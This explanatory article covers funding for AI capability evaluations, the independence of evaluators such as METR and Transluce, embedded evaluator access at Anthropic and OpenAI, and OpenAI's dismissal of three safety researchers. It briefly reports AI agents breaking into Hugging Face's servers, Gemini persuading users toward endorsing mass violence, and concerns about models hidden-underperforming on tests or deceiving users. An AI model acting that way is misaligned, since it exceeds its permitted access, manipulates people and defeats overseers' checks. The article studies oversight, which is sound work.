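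In the United States, the release of an AI model can now depend on the government's judgement of it, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June. Nobody outside the process knows which result would lead to a restriction, or whether two companies with the same result would be treated the same way. On 21 September 2026, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for compulsory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. The United States, China, Britain, France and Russia did not sign the call.

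## Who paid for evaluation work, and why did funders and researchers choose it?

Company promises and laws created demand for tests. Outside companies and governments, the main funder of work to build them was Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker funded mostly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. On 10 November 2023, eight days after the Bletchley summit, Ajeya Cotra, who worked there at the time, announced two calls for research in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023), one for benchmarks of AI agents and the other for studies of how language models might affect the world.

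### The case for harder tests

Open Philanthropy started from a disagreement among experts about AI agents. Some expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected modest effects in a few sectors. The benchmarks of 2023 could not settle this, because most asked self-contained questions and the few that tested agents mainly used games or simple errands, such as looking up a fact on a website. An agent could do such errands perfectly and still be far from able to do a person's job.

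Open Philanthropy wanted tests that would help people predict when agents could replace or outperform people in professions that employ a large share of the workforce, cause destruction on the scale of billions of dollars in losses or thousands of deaths, or speed up research enormously, especially on AI itself.

Open Philanthropy hoped that a high score would make a sceptic take these possibilities more seriously, and that a low score would reassure a worried expert for the time being. The 2022 forecasting tournament had shown that people could agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about catastrophe. Open Philanthropy saw some preliminary evidence in the tournament's follow-up that harder, more realistic tests could change minds.

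Cotra was more direct in an email to other people in the field, sent before the launch and later published in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (Cotra, 2023). The email said that better measurement could convince people that superhuman AI was close, if that was true, and would make it possible to tie precautions to measured abilities, which is the idea behind if-then commitments. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted people to act on the results, as well as to answer a scientific question.

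With its call, Open Philanthropy wanted to learn how competently agents could do tasks when they did not refuse. It would not pay for tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests, or of a model's values, ethics or fairness, so researchers who wanted to build propensity evaluations had to look for money elsewhere.

### Three criteria for a good benchmark

Open Philanthropy judged proposals mainly by three criteria, which it called "the three Cs".

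Open Philanthropy put construct validity first, meaning that a test should measure what it is meant to. Its example was that asking people how satisfied they are with their lives is a poor measure of well-being if they exaggerate to make a good impression. For AI agents, it preferred tasks from real professions, or tasks a criminal would have to do, such as the steps in identity theft. It held tests based on games to a higher standard, because optimists and sceptics would draw very different conclusions from the same chess victory.

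The second criterion was that at least some tasks should be consequential. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had proposed testing an AI by asking it to make a million dollars. An agent that could do so would clearly matter to the economy, whatever one's view of AI. Open Philanthropy accepted less ambitious tasks, but it wanted the hardest ones to take an expert in a fairly common and well-paid profession at least a few hours. This was demanding in 2023, but three years later the best models could finish software tasks that take a person about a week.

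The third criterion was a continuous scale, on which scores rise gradually as models improve. With the three marks of METR's twelve-task study, an agent that failed near the end could get the same mark as one that had only just earned partial credit. Open Philanthropy suggested several ways to get more out of each attempt:

- Experts could rate from 0 to 100 how close the agent came to finishing.
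- A person could help the agent whenever it got stuck, and count how often this was necessary.
- Testers could start the agent on a task that was already half done and see whether it could finish.
- The task itself could have a natural scale, such as how much the agent improves the accuracy of a small AI model.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it did not know how to guarantee that benchmark scores would rise gradually. Scores on several benchmarks had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50%, and Open Philanthropy could not rule out a similar jump on benchmarks for agents.

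The criteria also conflict. If a benchmark had ten realistic tasks that each took a professional a full day, timing three people on every task would take 30 working days, and each extra success would move the score by ten percentage points. Timing three people on each of a thousand two-minute questions would take less than half as long and produce a much finer scale, but the results would provide little evidence of whether an agent could do a day's work. The usual compromise is to mix short tasks with a few long ones, which Open Philanthropy also recommended.

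### What the $25 million paid for

Open Philanthropy expected to give each project between $300,000 and $3 million over six months to two years. It closed the call in July 2024 after granting $25 million.

Seven of those grants total about $9.3 million, of which about $5.8 million went to tests of hacking. The largest, $2.94 million, went to a team led by Percy Liang, one of the researchers behind HELM (Open Philanthropy, *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*). New York University received $2.08 million (Open Philanthropy, *New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*) and the University of Illinois $800,000 (Open Philanthropy, *University of Illinois Foundation LLM Hacking Benchmarks*) for similar projects. Hacking suits the three criteria well because professionals do it for a living, it can cause serious damage, and a program can check whether an attack worked.

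Two grants went to tests of whether agents could speed up AI research. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, records $1.05 million for the Algorithmic Research Group in *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking* (2024). Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University AI R&D Benchmark* describes the other grant, $863,000 for a project led by Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Funding a sceptic to write a test made sense if the funder wanted other sceptics to accept the results.

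The remaining two grants funded tests of ordinary professional work. Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* describes a $547,000 grant for a test based on the online work of software engineers, managers and accountants. The other grant, for a software engineering benchmark at Princeton, became the main example for people who thought the whole programme was a mistake.

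Governments soon used some of this work. Liang's group produced Cybench, a privately funded set of 40 hacking challenges. In late 2024, about a year after the call opened, the British and American institutes used it in their joint pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

The companion call was much smaller. Open Philanthropy closed it in May 2024 after making about $2 million in grants. The call was for randomised trials of whether language models make people more productive, polls about how people use them, and surveys of expert forecasts.

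### What was not working by 2025

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy opened another funding call, offering $200,000 to $5 million per project. By then, 16 companies had promised in Seoul to act on test results. Open Philanthropy wrote that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play, and gave three reasons.

The benchmarks were too easy or measured the wrong things. On LAB-Bench, a set of tasks from biology research, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat human experts in two of the five categories that testers used. Cybench tested skills that an attacker needs, but not the ability to discover flaws unknown to the software's makers, which are the most valuable kind. Tests like these can help rule out a danger when a model fails them. Open Philanthropy now wanted tests that could also provide compelling evidence, when a model did well,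 that it could cause serious harm. It asked for tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days. In 2023, it had asked for tasks that would take an ordinary expert a few hours.

The science behind the tests was also weak. Researchers could measure a model's current performance but not how much it would improve with better prompts, tools or further training. They did not know when a cheap test could predict the result of an expensive one. Open Philanthropy also asked how easily a developer could train a model to do worse on a test of dangerous abilities without anyone noticing.

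Finally, outside testers had too little access to models, and Open Philanthropy expected tighter security to make this worse. A developer that wants to stop spies from stealing a model has good reason to limit how many people can examine it closely. Open Philanthropy offered to pay for technical systems and audit procedures that would allow both tight security and more outside access.

At least one grant funded work on the second problem. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks* (2025) records $1.92 million over two years for Tatsunori Hashimoto's research on measurements that depend less on factors such as style. Style can affect a measurement because a judge may mark a long, tidy answer higher than a short one that is equally correct.

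Researchers mostly proposed new benchmarks. A week before the application deadline, an Open Philanthropy employee wrote in *Evals projects I'd like to see, and a call to apply* (2025) that the funder had received many strong benchmark proposals, but that plenty of promising work remained on access and the science of evaluation. The employee was most excited about access. The imbalance is understandable because a university team can build a benchmark alone, whereas a project on access needs a developer's cooperation.

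That year Open Philanthropy also issued a separate request for proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, including several ways of studying what happens inside a model (*TAIS RFP Research Areas*, Open Philanthropy, 2025).

### Other sources of money

The largest grant for evaluations in 2024 came from outside the usual AI safety funders. The Audacious Project, which is housed at TED, brings together wealthy donors to support a few large projects each year. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and RAND to develop and run tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR. The other recipients that year included a school meals programme and a foundation for the Great Barrier Reef, so general philanthropists had become willing to support AI testing. METR could not have applied to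 Open Philanthropy's 2023 call, because Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, was married to the head of METR's parent organisation.

Developers also funded outside research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropists in late 2023, partly to support independent and standardised evaluations. In 2024 Anthropic started its own programme to pay for outside evaluations, but did not announce a total budget. According to AINews' *Anthropic's New Initiative for Developing AI Model Evaluations* (2024), the programme covered weapons, self-replication, manipulation, and models that learn dangerous goals or deceive their users. Open Philanthropy's first call had left out the last of these. Meta's *Large Language Model (LLM) Evaluation Research Grant*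 invited university staff to propose new tests of language models, partly so that Meta's models could reach more people.

Other funders spread their money more widely. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest based partly on guesses, estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund made 89 AI safety grants totaling $35 million in 2025. The fund's donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is especially interested in ways to restrict AI, such as off-switches and speed limits. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave about $10 million to safety research in 27 grants. Neither figure shows how much went to evaluations.

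The British institute makes grants as well as running its own tests. It announced £8.5 million in 2024 for research on making society more resilient to AI, and £15 million with partners in 2025 for alignment research. Both programmes mostly supported work other than evaluations, but the institute has also paid outsiders smaller sums to write evaluations.

Some of the money for measurement is general support, which is hard to divide by subject. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. With earlier grants, the total since June 2022 is about $47.8 million. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, but it also studies data centres, computing costs and the pace of AI progress.

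| Payer | Amount | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, first call | $25 million | November 2023 to July 2024 | Benchmarks of AI agents |
| Open Philanthropy, companion call | about $2 million | November 2023 to May 2024 | Studies and forecasts of AI's effects |
| Audacious Project | about $38 million | October 2024 | Evaluations by METR and RAND |
| AI Safety Fund | over $10 million | Since late 2023 | Safety research, including evaluations |
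| Schmidt Sciences | about $10 million | 2025 | Safety research of many kinds |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35 million | 2025 | All its AI safety grants |
| Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI | $22.7 million | October 2026 | General support |
| American government | up to $10 million | 2024 | The whole of its institute |
| British government | £100 million | 2023 | The taskforce's starting budget |
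| British government | £66 million a year | 2026 | The whole of its institute |

These sums cover different periods and purposes, so they can't be meaningfully added up. In the United States, METR's share of the Audacious grant was larger than the government institute's entire 2024 budget, although METR could spend the money over several years. In Britain, by contrast, the government was the dominant payer. Its institute's current budget is about $86 million a year at $1.30 to the pound, more than three times what Open Philanthropy spent on its entire first call.

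### How large did evaluation become?

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) estimated that evaluations and benchmarks accounted for 68% of the $28 million that Open Philanthropy had given to technical safety research in 2024 as of October. It sorted the grants on Open Philanthropy's public list by subject, excluding those for policy. Grants for all other technical safety work had fallen from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and the analysis projected $10.8 million for the whole of 2024.

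Open Philanthropy's overall spending on technical safety had shrunk, and the call for benchmarks was the main exception. The figures therefore do not quite support the conclusion that evaluations took money from other research. If we project the evaluation grants to the end of the year in the same way, the total for 2024 comes to about $34 million. Open Philanthropy could have given all of that to other kinds of technical research and still been about 45% below its 2022 level.

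The 68% is a fairly rough estimate even for one funder in one year. The author sorted most grants by their names alone and acknowledged errors. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that evaluation grants did make up a lot of the technical grantmaking over the previous year, but that some grants approved in 2024 were not yet on the website. One large call for proposals also dominated the year, so the figure is a poor guide to other years.

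Evaluation made up a much smaller share of all spending on AI safety. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants, including policy work and training for newcomers, at about $400 million in 2025 and forecasts about $1 billion in 2026. A second round of benchmark grants as large as the first would have been about 6% of the 2025 figure. The $400 million is uncertain because it leaves out unpublished grants. It is plausible, though, since Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than $1 billion in total giving across all its causes in 2025.

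Staff numbers suggest a share somewhere in between. By McAleese's rough count, about 17% of the people working full time on technical safety in 2025 were at specialist evaluation organisations. The true share is probably higher, since the count leaves out evaluation work done elsewhere.

Nobody has a firm figure for the share of AI safety papers that are about evaluation. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and a lot of its research appears first as preprints or blog posts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) therefore drew its 1,780 safety papers partly from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Any share calculated from such a collection would depend heavily on whose websites were included. It would also depend on what counts as an evaluation paper, since most papers that propose a safety method also test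 it.

### Why testing was attractive in practice

Several practical reasons for funding tests are on record, including that people with power over AI use the results. Few research grants lead to a product that an official can use straight away. When Open Philanthropy launched its second call, it noted that governments had already used benchmarks from the first. It also encouraged applicants to write their tests in Inspect, the British institute's software, which would let a government run a new test with little extra work.

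Developers use the results too. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended a $500,000 grant for tests that the non-profit FAR.AI was developing for the EU's AI Office. It explained the grant by pointing to FAR.AI's earlier work, which had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when someone made the same request directly. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own tests for manipulation and reduced Gemini's compliance on these topics by more than 50 percentage points. Donors can follow the steps from a test to a change in a product, though this account comes from the organisation that was recommending the grant.

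The cost was also modest. The median of the seven grants from the first call was about $1.05 million. SB 1047, the Californian bill, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, about a hundred times as much. An outside team can test such a model by paying to use it over the internet, and Open Philanthropy included money for this in its grants. Anyone could apply, including people who worked alone.

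Testing also gave people a way into government and industry. The British and American institutes recruited from this small field, and Cotra, who had funded measurements, moved to METR to work on them. These moves show that the skills were in demand, but they are weak evidence of why people chose the subject, since most of them had worked on AI safety for years before such jobs existed.

Critics have proposed less flattering explanations for the funders' interest. One is that a finished benchmark gives a funder a concrete result to show, whereas theoretical research often produces nothing and a campaign for a law usually fails. Another is that AI companies like evaluations, so a funder who pays for them can stay on good terms with the companies. A third is that most grantmakers come from research and are more comfortable judging a research proposal than a political campaign.

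These are guesses about motives, and the people who made them more or less said so. The first fits some of the facts, since Open Philanthropy spent about twelve times as much on benchmarks as on its companion call. But Open Philanthropy had given a simpler reason in advance. It expected to reject more proposals under the companion call because that call was much broader and the proposals would vary more in how well they served its aims. The second guess is harder to test. Companies did welcome most evaluations, but a funder who wanted to test the strongest models would have needed the companies' cooperation whatever its motives.

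A documented reason can also be mistaken. The Open Philanthropy employee who answered the funding analysis argued that evaluations show people what models can do and how fast they are improving, which can lead people to invest more in safeguards. The analysis had predicted the opposite, that the world might understand very well how dangerous systems emerge and still fail to prevent or stop them.

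### Does paying for benchmarks speed up AI?

Some people thought the grants could do direct harm by helping developers build more capable models. A benchmark lets researchers try ten designs and keep the one that scores best. A good score can also attract investors by showing that a model is commercially useful. And to measure what current models can do, evaluators have to build a decent agent around them, which other people can then copy.

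Good Ventures was worried about the speed of AI progress, yet it was paying people whose other work was meant to increase that speed. Its *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* (2024) records $1,045,620 for a test of agents on software engineering, led by Karthik Narasimhan. Narasimhan's stated professional goal was to build intelligent agents, and his group had already helped to create SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults that developers later used to advertise their models. Critics raised a similar point about Carnegie Mellon, where the project's leader, Graham Neubig, had co-founded a company that builds software agents.

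Open Philanthropy had foreseen part of this problem. It refused proposals mainly aimed at designing better agents, although it accepted that a project might improve agents a little while measuring them. At a public webinar in November 2023, one of its staff said applicants should put most of their effort into measurement. In some cases researchers could keep a benchmark private, which makes it harder to train models on it. These rules limited how researchers could use the money, but a grant can still help a research group in general by paying its staff and adding to its reputation.

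Cotra wrote in the email that the work would probably bring superhuman AI closer. In the post that later published the email, *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities*, Cotra explained that speeding up AI was harmful, other things being equal, because the world was not ready for very powerful systems. But Cotra expected the benefits of a shared understanding, and of precautions tied to measured abilities, to outweigh this harm.

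Before going ahead, Cotra asked 47 experienced people in AI safety whether the call would do more good than harm, to guard against the "unilateralist's curse". If ten funders can each start a risky project alone, the most optimistic one will start it, even if the other nine are right that it is harmful.

| Overall view of the call | Replies |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
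| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |
| No reply | 17 |

Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. A more serious weakness of the survey is that Cotra chose whom to ask. The replies were also not anonymous, and Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field and had made clear that she wanted to go ahead. One critic argued that an independent party should have run the survey. The results are decent evidence that the call did not go against the opinion of most insiders, but weaker evidence that the insiders were right. The respondents' first reactions were also more divided than their final answers, with 11 of the 30 saying they felt torn.

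Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive on the call but thought its value depended on how much research on stronger agents it would pay for. He would have considered a $5 million training run on game environments bad, but thought runs costing less than about $1 million were probably fine. Jonathan Uesato, an AI researcher, was in favour of the call and would have been even more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities, because they are more clearly connected to safety and do less to advance AI in general.

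Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had no idea whether the call would be good or bad. He thought there was a good chance that evaluations would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. He also thought nobody had a workable plan for what to do if evaluations did show that a model was dangerous. He would have preferred to start work straight away on hard limits on AI abilities, and to use tests to check that developers kept to them. His objection is more basic than the one about speed, because the benefits Cotra expected depend on somebody acting on the results.

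No one knows how much the grants sped up progress. Developers already had strong commercial reasons to improve AI's coding, and SWE-bench existed before Princeton received the money. If companies would have built similar tests anyway, the grant did little harm, but also less good than its backers hoped. By the same reasoning, philanthropists have a better case for funding tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because such tests do little to sell a product and companies have less reason to pay for them.

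## How independent are the evaluators?

An evaluator can depend on a developer for money, access, staff or permission to publish, and may be independent in some of these ways but not others. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it needs access to their models, hires some of their former staff and lets them remove confidential details from its reports. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, but it has no legal power to make a developer share a model.

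### Money

METR gets most of its income from donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and funds that pool money from many donors. Britain's AI Security Institute has also given it money, and the European AI Office pays it for advice. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies.

METR used to be open to donations from employees of frontier AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now refuses any donation made or directed by such an employee. The stricter rule removes a conflict of interest, since many of these employees own shares that could lose value after a damaging report.

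Transluce, another American non-profit that evaluates AI, accepts such donations but discloses them. The table compares METR's rules with those in Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

| | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from developers | Has not accepted any | Allows it with disclosure, but has done no paid evaluations |
| Donations from developers' employees | Refuses them | Accepts them; they provided 38% of its revenue in 2025 |
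| Free use of developers' models | Accepts it | Allows it, and discloses it in the research concerned |

Anthropic's employees provided 32% of Transluce's revenue and OpenAI's employees 6%, both as unrestricted gifts. Transluce bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse. This rule protects individual evaluations fairly well, but Transluce would still lose about a third of its income if Anthropic's employees stopped giving.

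METR also uses a lot of free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) argues that accepting them is not very different from accepting cash, because tokens are the main product these companies sell. The argument is weak for tokens METR uses to test the company's own model, since METR gains little from them except the ability to do the test. It is stronger for tokens METR uses for its general research and engineering, because they save METR money it would otherwise have to raise, and the company can stop providing them.

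Gyges also sees an indirect financial tie between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. It later funded a RAND programme that gave money to METR. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

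When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt among the investors. METR lists Schmidt Sciences among its supporters, as well as grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money. Anthropic's announcement does not show how much of the company these investors own today.

A funder who owns shares in Anthropic gains when the company does well, so an evaluator that hopes for another grant might be reluctant to harm the company. No public evidence shows that this has influenced a METR report. METR has also had less direct contact with this funder than one might expect, because Cotra's marriage kept METR from applying for Open Philanthropy's benchmark grants. But METR's rule against company money doesn't rule out such influence, because it doesn't cover foundations whose donors own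 shares.

### Staff who move between organisations

Several people have worked in more than one part of the evaluation system. Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy co-founder who advised the team that became METR, now works at Anthropic on the design of its responsible scaling policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. METR reviews the risk reports that Anthropic publishes under that policy.

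In the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that Paul Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center and worked at the American institute. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its 2023 call for benchmarks that he was married to Ajeya Cotra, who ran the call and now works at METR.

This relationship came up again in 2026, after METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators was married to Christiano. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board only after the investigation ended. That is a good answer for that investigation, but the same question will arise whenever METR assesses OpenAI again.

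METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Its disclosures have been fairly frank. In one passage that Gyges quotes, METR says that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties this close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

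AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judging what models can do. One Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. Someone who has trained a frontier model is more likely to notice when a developer's account of its training omits something important, and few people outside these companies have that experience.

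Other industries have the same difficulty. Banks hire former bank examiners, and companies hire accountants from the firms that audit them. But American law usually makes senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they oversaw, and the partner who leads a public company's audit must step aside after five years. Evaluators could adopt similar rules, though these would be harder on a field with only about 100 specialists, by McAleese's rough count.

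### The search for a trusted auditor

These ties became a political issue in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company, and named METR as an example. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside large banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

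The White House wanted the industry to work out how to police itself. One official told Curi that the leading companies had to agree on what they wanted, and could slow down their own models if they thought the situation was so dire. That left open who would do the checking. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the top companies. Critics also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to figure out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes.

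These two complaints suggest opposite biases. An evaluator who is friends with a developer's staff might understate a danger, while one who has spent years warning of catastrophe might overstate it. Choosing a different evaluator could reduce one bias and increase the other.

People suggested several alternatives. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations concentrate on performance and neglect other things, such as how often a model writes insecure software. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. They would have the expertise and little reason to be lenient, but they would have a commercial interest in finding faults and learning their rivals' secrets. A former adviser to President Trump proposed the programmer John Carmack.

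An earlier note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explained that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Gyges thinks METR still can't do either. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also ask METR to leave, which a bank cannot do with its government supervisors. Amodei's comparison therefore reasonably describes where evaluators sit and what they see, but it is misleading about their power.

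### The dismissals at OpenAI

Soon afterwards, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what a company's staff may tell an outside evaluator. The company had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had described reports that OpenAI had fired three researchers and that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

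A week later, OpenAI accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain what they had done.

Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and that OpenAI had objected to how Korbak did it but had given no further details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. Balesni believed that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

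The two accounts do not entirely contradict each other, because an employee can have permission to speak to an evaluator and still share more than the company's rules allow. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

The dismissals could make evaluation harder whichever account is right. Investigators who receive thousands of records need employees to tell them which ones matter and what is missing. Employees who don't know why their colleagues lost their jobs may say as little as possible. The three researchers said they feared the dismissals would make people less open about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company.

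### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to act on its promise. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it could not publish all the information relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead study that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also said evaluators need to be independent, which includes not owning shares in the company they assess.

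Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) describes more of the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) describes these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, with the most detail on Apollo's.

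| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| What the company may redact | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
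| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they are justified, without revealing what they contain | How they affect its conclusions |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to speak to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo may publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Apollo's last condition is important because it lets OpenAI keep an employee's warning out of the report if Apollo has no other evidence for it, though a company may reasonably want to stop evaluators from publishing an employee's mistaken remark as fact. Apollo is still allowed to tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

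Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's agreements and thought the evaluators were good choices, but concluded that this limited access did not meet the promise Altman made in September. In its first project at OpenAI, for example, METR can decide what to look for, but only within the company's largest run of reinforcement learning so far (training in which a model learns from rewards).

METR had begun work at Anthropic well before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR prepared its November assessment of automated research at Anthropic. METR spent about 28 person-weeks there between 12 August and 29 October, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. Its staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

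The results depended a good deal on METR's judgement. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that recent progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. With a range this wide, an evaluator could favour a company through its choice of method, without misreporting any number. Because of the redactions, readers cannot check that choice.

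According to METR, Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the published version of this assessment, whereas the terms Anthropic announced in October limit redactions to narrow categories. The work started earlier, which may explain the difference. If the narrower terms apply to later reports, comparing those reports' redactions with this one's will show how much the terms help.

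According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know which developer it belongs to, and they refer to it by a codename. This helps METR keep the trust of competing companies, but it also means that few colleagues can notice if a team has become too sympathetic to the company it is working with.

The best evidence of METR's independence is that it has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found the argument in that section of Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, even after Anthropic had shown it five passages redacted from the public version, given it a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. But neither finding forced Anthropic to delay a model,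 so these cases don't show what would happen if an evaluator's conclusion threatened an important product.

### Possible remedies

Critics of Anthropic's arrangement pointed to the auditing industry's record and called for stronger government regulation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). The comparison with auditing is useful because most of the proposed remedies already exist in finance, where each has had its own problems.

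Commercial auditors could solve the shortage of staff. Booz Allen and Accenture are far larger than METR, and Anthropic already uses Accenture as an evaluator. But companies normally pay their own auditors, which may also hope to sell them other services. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic to help other companies use Claude. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to many risky mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. The White House Accord requires an outside auditor but leaves the company to hire it.

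Pooled funding would stop an evaluator's income from depending on any one developer. Philanthropic pools already support METR, but they depend on donors' continuing interest, and some of the donors may own shares in AI companies. A compulsory fee on all large developers would be more reliable. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority funds itself this way, by charging the financial firms it supervises. The body that collected the fees would also have to choose the evaluators, because developers could otherwise still favour lenient ones.

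Neither of these remedies would get an evaluator into a company that refused to admit it. That would require a legal right of access, which the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission in some circumstances. The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a provider that refuses. Henry Papadatos of the French non-profit SaferAI told Curi that companies' voluntary efforts were good, but that he did not consider relying on their goodwill sufficient. Even with a legal right of access, employees might not speak freely, and evaluators can demand a document only if they suspect it exists.

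*Government testing* removes the need for company money and gives the tester access to secret knowledge about weapons, but it makes the tester depend on politicians. Britain's institute, for example, lost its early access to American models for 17 days at the White House's request. Government institutes also recruit from the same companies and non-profits as other evaluators, so they would do little to reduce close ties among staff.

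Some smaller steps would not need a new law. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a test is repeatable, a second evaluator can run it and compare the results, so the first evaluator's independence matters less.

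Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks much of this discussion has started in the wrong place, because AI safety has no equivalent of the agreed rules that financial auditors use to check a company's accounts. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence, because researchers cannot develop good standards from judgements they cannot examine.

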